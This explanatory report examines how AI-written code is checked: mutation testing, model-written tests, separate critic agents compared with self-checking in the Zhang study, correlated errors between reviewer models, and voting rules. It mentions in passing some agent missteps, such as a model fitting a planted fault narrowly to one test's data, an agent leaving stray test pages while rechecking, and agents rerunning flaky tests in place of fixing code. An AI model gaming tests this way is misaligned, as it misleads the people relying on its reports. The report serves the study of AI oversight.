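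For *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) collected 6,066 faulty programs written by models, deliberately choosing faults that few tests would expose. They assembled sets of model-written tests with the highest coverage or mutation score available. The tests' inputs made roughly a third of the programs behave wrongly, but the assertions caught only 1% to 2% of the faults, mainly because the expected results were wrong.

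When a model wrote the expected results from the task description, without seeing the code, fault detection improved by only about 6.6% on average. Choosing tests by mutation score was also little better than choosing them by coverage. Hamidi and colleagues deliberately studied hard faults, having excluded more than 43,000 that almost any test would reveal. To catch the faults that remain, someone has to check the expected values against the specification.

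Zhao and colleagues consider mutation testing inapplicable when the aim is to find a bug already in the code. Mutation testing requires every test to pass on the unmodified code, which excludes the tests that expose the bug.

### Letting a model choose the faults

Rule-based tools make the same kinds of change everywhere, and many of the resulting faults would never matter. Meta has models write mutants that resemble the faults it worries about. In the system Foster and colleagues describe, a model reads an account of an earlier privacy fault, along with a piece of code and its tests, and writes a version of the code with a similar fault. The system keeps mutants that the existing tests miss, filters out those that seem equivalent to the original code, and has a model write a test to detect each remaining mutant.

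Meta ran the system on 10,795 classes (units of code) in late 2024. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, about half of which seemed to change the code's behaviour. It then generated 571 tests. Engineers reviewed 191 of these and accepted 73%. Of the tests they rated for relevance to privacy, they judged only 36% to be related to it, so the model often wrote tests that didn't address the concern it had been given. The engineers accepted many of the other tests because they covered awkward cases.

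Meta later used the same method to look for bugs in new changes. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that reads a change, infers its purpose and lists what could go wrong. The model then plants each fault in the old version of the code and writes a test that detects it. The system runs these tests on the new version. A test that passes on the old code but fails on the new code may have detected either a real bug or a change the programmer intended.

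Telling real bugs from intended changes was the hard part. Models and rule-based programs screened the failures, which cut human review by about 70%. Meta's team then asked engineers about 41 of the failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures. The other 33 were not confirmed as bugs, but engineers said that dismissing an intended change took only a few minutes. Finding about one serious bug for every ten questions is worth that time, though Meta ran the system only on changes it had already classed as risky.

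Models sometimes write faults that are too narrow to be useful. In one example from Egashira and colleagues, a model had to write a fault that a particular test would detect. It copied the test's data into the fault, so the program went wrong only for three specific website names. When told to change the program's logic, the model wrote a fault that affected any three names. An auditor should give its model the same instruction.

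### Judging tests by reading alone

There is little evidence on how well models judge tests without running anything. In the most direct study, *RM -RF*, Bruches, Grebenkin and colleagues (2026) showed models some code, its tests and one new test, and asked whether the new test would raise the mutation score. Four models not trained for this task had F1 scores between 0.45 and 0.61, where 1 is perfect. Training on thousands of examples brought the best model to 0.63.

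The trained model also rated 27% of the tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash as useful, but running them showed that only 8% were. Judging the tests by reading them took hours, while building and running the projects took days. All of these models were small and are now old, so current models may do considerably better.

In Leith's study, AI agents using newer models graded 984 tests on seven points, including whether each assertion checked what the test claimed. They first read only the source, then reconsidered two of the points after seeing which mutants each test had detected. The agents rated 19 tests as having weak assertions, and closer inspection confirmed a defect in every one. But undoing the code change that each test accompanied exposed 11 more defective tests that the agents hadn't rated as weak, so they found at most 19 of 30. If this pattern holds elsewhere, a team can trust such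 an auditor when it objects to a test, but not when it finds nothing wrong.

### End-to-end, property and differential tests

Most of the shop's tests are unit tests, which check one small part of a program by itself. Even a unit test that detects every planted fault can miss problems outside that part or on inputs its writer never considered. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three other kinds of test to cover these gaps.

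An end-to-end test operates the running program as a user would. For the shop, it would put an item in the cart, enter a discount code, pay, and check the amount on the confirmation page. If the checkout page never called `apply_discount`, the function's unit tests would still pass, but this test would fail. Osmani would choose end-to-end tests over any other kind because it is hard to pass one without a working feature. But they are slower than unit tests and more often flaky, and he warns that agents learn from flaky tests to rerun a test when they should fix the code. An end-to-end test can also be hollow, for example if it checks that the customer reached the confirmation page but not that they paid the right amount.

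A property test states a rule that must always hold, and a library generates many inputs to try to break it. This example uses the Python library Hypothesis.

```python
@given(price=st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=1000))
def test_total_is_never_negative(price):
    assert apply_discount(cart_of(price), "TEN_OFF") >= 0
```

On the author agent's original code, this test fails as soon as the library tries a price below 10. Its main advantage over a unit test with a chosen input is that nobody has to think of a cart worth 4. The inputs also don't depend on which cases the agent that wrote the code thought of. But the rule covers only one aspect of the total. If the calculator added the discount, every total would be too high and this test would still pass, so the shop also needs the test that expects exactly 40.

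A differential test runs an old and a new version of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. It is most useful when a team rewrites or moves code whose behavior should stay the same. If the shop replaced its price calculator, it could run a sample of past orders through both versions. The comparison might show that the new version rounds percentage discounts differently, which a unit test would miss if its prices never needed rounding. Osmani advises ignoring irrelevant differences, such as spacing, and keeping a list of approved changes. The shop would need such a list if its old calculator allowed negative totals, because a corrected version would produce different totals for every cart worth less than the discount.

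## Why a separate checker can help, and how much it does

A verifier agent is often the same model as the author agent, so it has no obvious advantage in skill. The case for using one anyway rests on three premises:

1. Finding a fault takes less work than producing correct code.
2. A checker with a fresh context doesn't carry over the author's assumptions.
3. The checker can get the evidence it needs.

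A separate checker is worth paying for if finding faults is easier than writing code. Otherwise, a team could spend the money on a second attempt. A checker that shares the author agent's assumptions will tend to miss the same faults, and one without evidence can only guess. The studies in this section cover author agents that make mistakes, not ones that try to mislead a checker.

### Whether finding a fault takes less work

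The author agent has to make `apply_discount` work for every cart and every code, while a verifier can reject it by finding a single failure, such as the cart worth 4 and the code worth 10, without working out a repair. Trębacz and colleagues make the same argument about tokens. Writing a correct change often takes a broad search, while refuting one usually takes a few well-chosen guesses and a check of each.

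They tested this with faults in OpenAI's own code that an earlier review model had reported and people had confirmed. They varied how many tokens a newer reviewer, GPT-5.1-Codex, could use and measured how many of the faults it found. The reviewer found a large share of the serious faults with a small fraction of the tokens the author agent had used. Using more tokens mostly reduced false alarms and brought the reviewer's confidence closer to its actual accuracy.

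The reviewer consistently found fewer of the known faults in code that Codex had written than in code that people had written, and its recall on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The same underlying model writes Codex's code and reviews it, so any fault left in that code has already got past the model once, which may make it harder for the reviewer to see. Other differences between the two groups of changes could also contribute to the gap. Whatever the cause, the lower recall is the relevant figure for a pipeline in which agents write most of the code.

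Recall in this study covers only faults that people had already identified, so the reviewer lost nothing by missing a fault that everyone else had overlooked. An earlier reviewer had supplied the list of known faults, so the list over-represents the kinds that such reviewers notice. The study also had no way to check whether new faults raised by the reviewer were real. The results support the claim that a reviewer can find many ordinary faults cheaply, but they don't show what share of all faults it finds.

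A more basic limit is that approving a program means concluding that no input makes it fail, whereas one failing input is enough to reject it. Even rejecting a program is hard if failing inputs are hard to find. Suppose a checker tried carts at random, with whole-number prices from 0 to 999. A discount code worth 10 produces a negative total for ten of those thousand prices, so the checker would need 100 tries on average. If one input in a million failed, it would need a million. A verifier that reads the program can need far fewer tries, because it can notice the bare subtraction on line 8 and try a small cart. Its advantage depends on the program containing such clues.

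The advantage can disappear, for example when there is a race between two processes. Suppose `already_used` searches the log, and a customer places two orders with the same code at the same moment, one on a phone and one on a laptop. Two copies of `apply_discount` run side by side, and each searches the log for an earlier use before writing its own entry. If both search before either writes, both find nothing and the customer gets the discount twice.

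The two searches and two writes can happen in six different orders, and four of them let the code through twice. A test that sends one request after the other produces only the two safe orders. Real functions have more steps. With ten in each copy, there are 184,756 possible orders, and the harmful ones may occur only when the requests arrive within a few milliseconds of each other.

An experienced reviewer may suspect a race from the code's layout, but to confirm it or rule it out, they must know which steps the database treats as a single operation, what the accounts service locks and for how long, and what happens if one request fails halfway. The author agent needed the same answers to write the function correctly. Checking a repair is no easier, because if the author agent adds locks, the reviewer must also consider whether two requests could wait for each other forever. For code like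 this, a proper check takes about as much work as writing the code, and a quick check shows little about whether the code is correct.

### Whether a fresh context removes the author's assumptions

An author agent that assumed early on that the price calculator never returns a negative number will probably still assume it when rereading its code. A verifier in a new session never made that assumption, so it has to work out whether the calculator's subtraction can make the total negative.

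But a reviewer can also pick up the assumption from the code. Suppose the author agent had left a comment above line 8 of `apply_discount` that read `# subtract() never goes below zero`. A fresh reviewer that relied on the comment would have no reason to open the calculator. *CodeJudgeBench* (2026) found that misleading comments and changes to variable names affected the verdicts of all 26 models it tested as judges of code. *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues) likewise found that superficial features changed how models judged programs with identical behaviour. Telling the models to write test cases before scoring didn't remove the bias.

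A new session still uses the same model. If training has taught the model to read "one use per customer" in a particular way, it will probably read it that way again. A new session can remove only the mistakes that came from the earlier conversation.

A verifier that starts afresh also lacks useful knowledge. The author agent may have tried the obvious solution an hour earlier and found that another service rejects it. A verifier that doesn't know this may demand that solution.

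### Seventeen ways to organise the checking

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, Cornell University and Alibaba, October 2026) is the broadest comparison of self-checking with separate checking. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools and decides when its work is finished. The study added 17 checking arrangements to the same harness and tested them with seven coding models: two Qwen models, two DeepSeek models, GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.7-Code and MiniMax-M2.5.

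The models worked on 31 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent solves practical problems through a computer's command line, and about 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from open-source Python projects. Each model was meant to attempt each task three times under each arrangement, and automatic graders decided whether it succeeded. Without added checking, the models solved an average of 55.1% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 70.9% of the SWE-bench tasks. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks partly to leave room for scores to rise or fall, so added checking could help less on a team's ordinary work.

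The 17 designs fall into four layers, according to when the checking happens and who does it.

- **Initial instructions.** The harness tells the author agent at the start to run its work, inspect the output and fix any defects.
- **Reminders.** The harness repeats this while the author agent is working, either every few turns or after it edits a file.
- **Completion gates.** When the author agent tries to finish, the harness sends it back. The mildest gate asks it to inspect its changes, and the harshest rejects the work and tells it to continue.
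- **Independent review.** A separate critic starts in a fresh context, examines the work, runs its own checks and returns its findings to the author agent for repair. The critic can't alter the work.

The table shows the range of average gains within each layer, in percentage points, and the total cost as a multiple of the cost without added checking. Each design has one result per model on each benchmark, and the last column shows how many of those results were worse than without added checking.

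| Layer | Designs | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench | Results that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instructions | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× | 9 of 28 |
| Reminders | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× | 11 of 42 |
| Completion gates | 8 | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76× | up to 1.56× | 27 of 112 |
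| Independent review | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× | 5 of 56 |

Independent review gave the largest gains and the fewest losses. It was also cheap, because the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, whose output tokens cost less than a quarter of what Qwen3.7-Max, one of the author agents, charges. The critic improved the work of more expensive models, which is further evidence that finding faults can take less effort than writing correct code.

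The completion gates are the fairest comparison because they also reopen the work at the end. The eight gates gained an average of 3.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.6 on SWE-bench, while the four critic designs gained an average of 7.7 and 5.4. Extra checking alone therefore doesn't explain the critics' advantage.

However, one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, inflates the SWE-bench figure because it gained 13.8 to 20.7 points from the critic designs. Across the other six models, the four designs raised SWE-bench accuracy by an average of only 1.9 to 4.8 points, while the best completion gate, which rejected the author agent's work early enough to leave time for repairs, raised it by 6.7. That gate cost about one and a half times as much as no checking, so the critic was still better value. But for these six models, the SWE-bench results don't show that a separate critic produces more correct code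 than a demanding self-check.

The five losses under independent review were small. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi lost 1.2 points with one design. On SWE-bench, Qwen3.7-Max lost 1.1 points with one design and GLM-5.2 lost 3.4 with another, while DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 3.4 and 2.3 with two. Each model made roughly 90 attempts per design on each benchmark, so one attempt changes the score by about a point, and losses of this size could be due to chance. Some of the gates caused larger losses. DeepSeek V4-Flash lost 10.7 points on Terminal-Bench with an automated message to run checks, and DeepSeek V4-Pro lost 9.2 on SWE-bench with a similar message to inspect its changes.

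Self-checking can do harm because the agent doing it can also edit the work. One Terminal-Bench task required a server that published different web pages from different branches of a repository. Kimi passed this task without a gate, but when a gate prompted it to recheck its work, it published test pages, left them there and failed. The critic couldn't make this mistake, although an author agent can still break something while acting on the critic's findings.

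Even very light checking was useful. Without reminders, the author agents ran a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files. Reminders raised average accuracy in most designs and reduced how much text the agents wrote, so on SWE-bench, runs with reminders cost less. The effect also depended on how the harness delivered the reminder. On SWE-bench, a reminder after each edit raised accuracy by 3.6 points when sent as a system message (the channel for standing instructions) but lowered it by 0.3 points when sent as a user message. The user-message version also lacked a label marking the reminder as automated, so the channel may not be the only cause of the difference.

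### How the critic found faults, and when that wasn't enough

In one Terminal-Bench task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern that picks out dates from log lines containing an IP address. Its pattern worked only if the date came after the address, but the model tested it and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date first, and the pattern missed it. MiniMax-M2.5 corrected the mistake and passed.

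In another task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and its own checks on valid and invalid transactions all passed. The critic tried a subtraction that made a balance negative and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign where the COBOL version wrote none, which broke the record format. The critic and the author were both Qwen3.7 models, so a checker doesn't need to come from another company to notice what the author overlooked.

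The date example is weaker evidence for a fresh context because, in a different run, MiniMax found the same fault by itself after a completion gate rejected its work. It could recheck the assumption once it had evidence that its answer might be wrong. Part of a critic's value may come from giving the author agent a specific failure to reproduce, rather than a general instruction to look again.

A correct finding also has to come early enough for the fault to be fixed. GLM-5.2 was writing code that runs several tasks at once and cleans up after them if a user cancels. Its critic confirmed that the cleanup was incomplete, but GLM-5.2 reached the 45-minute limit before fixing it.

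Zhang and colleagues also tried the designs on 18 visual and interactive tasks that have no automatic grader, such as a tower-defence game and a spreadsheet. Human raters compared each result with one made without added checking. Independently reviewed work won more comparisons than it lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points. The margin was −3.2 points for initial instructions, −3.2 for reminders and +2.7 for the completion gate. The raters worked for the company's own data team, but favouritism is unlikely because they did not know which result was which.

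These results don't isolate the effect of a fresh context. The critic was a different model from all seven author agents, so the gains combine the effects of a new session and a different model. Separating the two would require having the author agent's own model review the work in a new session.

### What the critic should see

If a critic picks up the author's assumptions, it should do worse when it reads the author's full working record, including reasoning and commands, than when it sees only the task and the changes. It should also do better when it bases its checks on the task requirements alone than when it also uses the author's claims. Zhang and colleagues tested all four combinations of what the critic reads and what it bases its checks on.

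| Critic sees | Critic's checks start from | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | The task | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task and changes | The author's claims as well | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task, changes and working record | The task | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Task, changes and working record | The author's claims as well | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The working record helped by about two and a half points on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench, it helped the critic that also used the author's claims but hurt the one that worked from the task alone. The benchmarks probably differ because a Terminal-Bench task can involve installing programs or starting servers, which a list of changed files doesn't fully describe, while a SWE-bench solution is mostly visible in the changed code. On the visual tasks, critics that saw only the changes did better, with a margin of 21.2 points against 13.2 for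 those that saw the working record. When the harness also required critics to look at the finished product, the margins were closer, at 23.8 and 21.6 points.

Reading the record raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. The record can also make faults harder to find. Guo and colleagues tested six reviewers on GPT-5.4's attempts to resolve issues. None of the six achieved its best balance between catching faulty changes and passing acceptable ones when given the full record. One of them, Qwen 2.5 32B, caught only 17% of omissions with the full record.

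Starting from the task had no consistent advantage either. It gained about a point more on Terminal-Bench, but the comparison without the working record is unreliable because the two designs had different baseline accuracies. The critic that also used the author's claims raised accuracy from 56.8% to 62.7%, and the one that worked from the task alone raised it from 55.1% to 62.0%. On SWE-bench, starting from the task was better without the record and worse with it.

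Zhang and colleagues recommend giving the critic the task and the changes by default. This is sensible given the cost, but the results don't support a rule that a verifier must never see the author's reasoning.

An experiment by Guo and colleagues also supports this. They had a model write a test for each issue and worried that seeing the author agent's change first might bias the test in its favour. They found no test that passed on the agent's change and failed on the correct solution, and tests written without seeing the change were worse. The author agent's own account of its work can also help. When the researchers planted 24 omissions, the agents' reports revealed 19 of them. A verifier can use such a report to decide where to look, as long as it checks each claim itself.

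### More rounds and more critics

A team can extend independent review by repeating the cycle of review and repair or by having several critics review the same work at once. Zhang and colleagues tested both on Terminal-Bench, starting from the design in which the critic sees the changes and uses the author agent's claims. The cost is per attempt at a task and includes the author agent's work.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt |
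|---|---|---|
| No added checking | 56.8% | – |
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |
| One critic, two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |

The first round of review added 5.9 points and the second added 2.9, but the third and fourth together added only 0.5. Four critics working at the same time did almost as well as four rounds and cost 19% less. The critics cost about 14 cents in both cases, so the saving came from the author agent, which received all the findings together and revised its work once instead of after every round.

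The averages again hide large differences between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi from 60.7% to 58.3%. A team should therefore test a second round with its own author agent before paying for one on every change.

### Whether the checker can get the evidence

Line 8 of `apply_discount` stores whatever `subtract` returns. A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can't tell whether `subtract` stops at zero, so it may raise a false alarm or miss a serious bug. A reviewer that can open the calculator's code can find out in seconds, and one that can run code can test a cart worth 4.

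Trębacz and colleagues measured this difference by having people judge review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the diff, it found many high-impact problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and permission to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, whereas making the instructions stricter or looser usually reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Because the reviewer received both abilities at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each one helped. Further training for code review improved the results again. Reviewing only the diff is still the fastest option.

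Guo and colleagues call a disputed point "groundable" if an independent check can settle it. Whether `subtract` stops at zero is groundable, because running it gives the answer. They compared how six reviewers judged changes when given unchecked notes and when given official test results instead. One of the six, GPT-4.1, judged every change correctly once it had the test results. The table shows how all six judged the same 90 faulty and 32 acceptable changes.

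| Reviewer | Faulty changes caught, unchecked notes → test results | Acceptable changes rejected, unchecked notes → test results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% → 98% | 75% → 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 69% → 96% | 66% → 9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 43% → 91% | 44% → 47% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 51% → 100% | 41% → 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 28% → 90% | 19% → 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% → 100% | 62% → 0% |

The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Size was a poor guide to performance. When given unchecked notes, the largest Qwen model caught the fewest faults, and the small Llama model did better with test results than GPT-4.1 did without them. The researchers compared using other reviewers, taking more votes from the same reviewer, and providing better evidence. Only better evidence helped consistently.

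The official tests also defined which changes were faulty, so a reviewer could have scored 100% by repeating their results. Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected nearly half of the acceptable changes. In a separate set of correct changes, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes rejected a change by claiming that the official tests had failed, while citing a result that showed they had passed. When a test result is enough to decide whether to accept a change, an ordinary program should act on it without asking a model to interpret it.

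A second experiment separates finding a fault from understanding it. The researchers took correct changes and deleted one branch from each, so that the code still ran but no longer handled some case. Before they told the models what was missing, Llama caught 7% of these 15 omissions and GPT-4.1 caught 53%. Afterwards, both caught all 15. A reviewer may therefore miss an omission it is able to recognise because nothing in the evidence points to it.

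Models can also ignore test results. Farrag reports that Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is LLM-as-Judge for Patch Correctness Assessment?*, told two models that all tests had passed and found no significant effect on their judgements. This needn't contradict the results above, because the official test results included failures and bore directly on the disputed requirement. A statement that everything passed may give a reviewer little to work with. The three tests for `apply_discount`, for example, all pass. Whether a model is right to disregard such a statement depends on what the tests check. In Farrag's own replication, showing reviewers the results of a requirement's examples had only a small effect.

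New changes have no official tests, so Guo and colleagues used newly written tests instead. These tests and the pipeline's other automatic checks decided only 36 of 121 attempts. The other 85 went to Llama 3.1 8B, which abstained on 13 of them and made 19 of the pipeline's 21 false rejections.

Attempts to get more use out of the written tests mostly failed. Rerunning 18 tests that hadn't worked in more faithful copies of the projects' environments produced no new decisions, because the tests themselves were faulty. Automatic repair raised the number of usable results from 13 to 16 out of 32. Irrelevant evidence can also mislead a reviewer. During development, an error message unrelated to the change led the reviewer to reject four of five correct changes. A pipeline should therefore run each check on the code both before and after the change, and report only the differences.

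A change can pass a benchmark's official tests and still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) examined changes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified and identified a flaw in the benchmark's validation process that weakens those tests. This flaw affects both large studies in this section, because Zhang and colleagues used tasks from this benchmark and Guo and colleagues took their labels from its tests. A critic would get no credit for finding a fault the tests miss, and in Guo and colleagues' study a reviewer that rejected a faulty change that passed the tests would appear to have made a mistake.

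Finally, some evidence takes more work to gather than the decision justifies. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) points out that running a test suite settles whether a change passes it, but each verdict can require fetching the code, building it, setting up an isolated environment and running the tests. This work adds up in model training, where a single run may need verdicts on around 100,000 candidate changes. A team reviewing a pull request has less to do, because CI has usually built the program and run its tests already. The verifier then only has to run extra checks for the problems it suspects, such as trying a cart worth 4.

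## Using a different model or several reviewers

A second verifier agent adds nothing if it misses the same faults as the first, even if it uses a different model and catches 80% of faults when tested alone.

### Correlated error

Two reviewers have correlated errors if they tend to miss the same faults. Suppose each misses a share *p* of all faults, and the correlation between their misses is *r*, where 0 means the misses are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The share that both miss is

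joint miss = *p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If each reviewer misses 20% of faults and their misses are uncorrelated, both miss 0.2² = 4%. If *r* is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. Out of 100 faults, the first reviewer misses 20, of which the second catches 16 if their misses are uncorrelated but only 8 if *r* is 0.5.

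Reviewers with nothing in common can still make correlated errors, because some faults are hard for everyone to find. Suppose half of all faults are obvious, like the missing floor in `apply_discount`, and every reviewer catches them. The other half are obscure, like two orders racing to use the same discount code, and each reviewer independently misses 40% of them. Each reviewer then misses 20% of all faults, but two reviewers miss the same 8%, twice the 4% expected if their errors were uncorrelated. The correlation between their errors is 0.25.

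### Who can block a change

A team with several reviewers needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The next table assumes that each reviewer misses 20% of faulty changes and rejects 10% of correct ones. The correlation between reviewers applies to both kinds of error.

| Rule | Faulty changes missed, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | Correct changes rejected, *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
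| Two reviewers, either may block | 4% | 12% | 19% | 14.5% |
| Two reviewers, both must object | 36% | 28% | 1% | 5.5% |
| Three reviewers, two must agree | 10.4% | 15.2% | 2.8% | 6.4% |

For three reviewers, the correlation between pairs doesn't fully determine the result, so the table shows the result if all three behave like a single reviewer on half of the changes and decide independently on the rest.

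Letting either of two reviewers block a change catches more faults but nearly doubles the false alarms if the reviewers are uncorrelated. Requiring both to object reduces false alarms but misses more faults. A two-of-three vote reduces both kinds of error, but a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between reviewers removes about half of the improvement. If 10 changes in 100 are faulty, about 47% of a single reviewer's rejections are correct. At the same correlation, the share is 40% when either of two reviewers can block a change and 60% when two of three must agree.

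These rules apply to verdicts on a whole change, but voting on individual findings can fail in another way. Suppose three reviewers examine `apply_discount` separately and only one notices the race between two orders. If the pipeline keeps only findings that at least two reviewers reported, it discards the most valuable one. Showing that finding to the other two reviewers and asking whether it is real works better, because confirming a reported fault is often easier than noticing it. This vote can remove false alarms, but it can't find a fault that nobody reported.

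### How often models make the same mistakes

Most of the evidence on shared errors is indirect, because it comes from programs that models wrote rather than from reviews. Still, a model that would make a mistake when writing code is a poor choice for catching the same mistake in someone else's code.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson. In the original, 27 people each independently wrote a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and their versions often failed on the same inputs. Ron and colleagues gave the task to five agent systems running 23 models, obtained 48 versions good enough to test, and ran each on a million random inputs. On 429 inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were unrelated.

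One geometry mistake accounted for most of the faulty versions. The program had to check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in versions from several agent systems. Of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent systems, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, so a reviewer model from another company might well have approved the formula.

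Combining versions still helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible group of three, which cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million inputs. Part of this gain was easy because 27 of the 48 versions never failed, so about 60% of the groups had a flawless majority. The worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting suppressed failures unique to one bad version, but not those that several versions shared.

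The same pattern holds across many more tasks. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. It defines two programs as failing independently if the chance that both fail a test equals the product of their separate chances. For example, two independent programs that each fail 6 of 30 tests should share 1.2 failures on average. About 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failures than this rule predicts, rising to 72% on tests of extreme inputs. Some of this overlap will arise because some tests are harder than others.

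Nogueira and colleagues then measured how much of the gain expected from independent failures majority voting achieved in practice. Votes among three and five programs drawn from the whole pool, which mixed models, achieved 43% and 44% of that gain, respectively. When all the programs came from one model, the figures were 27% and 24%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when it asked for an unconventional solution.

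However, the groups of five from a single model solved more of the problems overall, 94% compared with 91% for mixed groups. Stronger models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, because more of their programs passed the initial screening. A team choosing between two copies of a strong model and a strong model paired with a weak one faces the same trade-off.

The benefit of mixing models may also shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions and found that two models often chose the same wrong answer. This happened more often if they shared a developer or a basic design, or if both were accurate. One explanation is that accurate models get the easier questions right, so their remaining errors are mostly on questions with a wrong answer that is easy to mistake for the right one.

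There is less evidence on judging than on writing. *SLR-Eval* (2026) had models grade software designs against lists of criteria, with nine model judgements on each criterion. All nine agreed 86% of the time. A single judgement matched a human reviewer's on 89.9% of criteria, and the majority of nine matched it on about 91%. If each judgement had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 criteria. But the two human reviewers agreed on only 89.6% of criteria, which limits how high any judge could score. Where they agreed, the majority matched them 95.8% of the time, so the nine judgements shared at least some errors.

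### Whether models favour their own code

A model might also pass its own faulty code out of leniency, because it prefers code written the way it writes. It would then judge the same fault more harshly in another model's code, which it would not do if a blind spot made it miss the fault everywhere.

*Style, Not Self* (2026) tested for self-preference by showing models two solutions to the same MBPP exercise without saying which model wrote each. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time. Gemini also chose Claude's over DeepSeek's 63.4% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 64.2% of the time, so Claude's extra preference for its own solutions was about 11 points. That extra preference disappeared when Claude's solutions were paired with Gemini's, which also come with documentation. DeepSeek, which writes terse code, preferred the other model's solution in every pairing.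 The paper attributes the self-preference it found to surface features that an ordinary program could remove before the review.

Older models show a similar pattern when they grade one program at a time. Of the five most reliable judges in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025), only GPT-4 overrated its own code more than other models' code, and only slightly. Overrating code in general was a larger problem than favoring their own. GPT-3.5, one of the other four judges, overrated its own code by an average of 0.13 points and a CodeLlama model's code by 0.14.

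A reviewer model's overall strictness can matter more than its favouritism toward its own work. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) had Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code write research papers and review one another's. Every author, including Codex itself, received its lowest scores from Codex and its highest from Kimi Code. The two reviewers' scores differed by an average of 2.8 points. The study covered papers rather than code, but Mahmud's chip-design experiment also found that models differ widely in how often they reject correct work. A team that switches reviewers to avoid favouritism may mainly notice a change in strictness.

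These studies give little reason to think that a model reviews its own code more leniently. They don't rule out that a reviewer misses the same kinds of faults as the model that wrote the code. That would explain why OpenAI's reviewer found fewer of the known faults in code by Codex than in code by people.

### Claude and Codex reviewing each other

*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which ran in OpenAI's Codex agent, on the same 116 tasks. Both models have since been superseded. The tasks were medium and hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems with hidden tests. All appeared after the models' training data ended, so neither model could have memorised the answers.

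One model wrote a draft in Python. The reviewer read the problem and the draft, without running anything, and returned either the original draft or a corrected version as the final program. This reviewer did more than a verifier agent as defined here, because it could replace the author's code instead of only reporting faults. In the table, a repaired draft failed the hidden tests before the review and passed them afterwards, and a broken draft passed before the review and failed afterwards.

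| Author | Reviewer | Tasks solved | Drafts repaired | Drafts broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

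Claude's review raised Codex's success rate by 18.1 percentage points, while Codex's review lowered Claude's by 8.6 points. Both changes were statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (adjusted p = 0.001 and 0.046). Reviewing its own drafts raised Codex's success rate by 12.9 points (p = 0.022), whereas Claude repaired as many of its own drafts as it broke.

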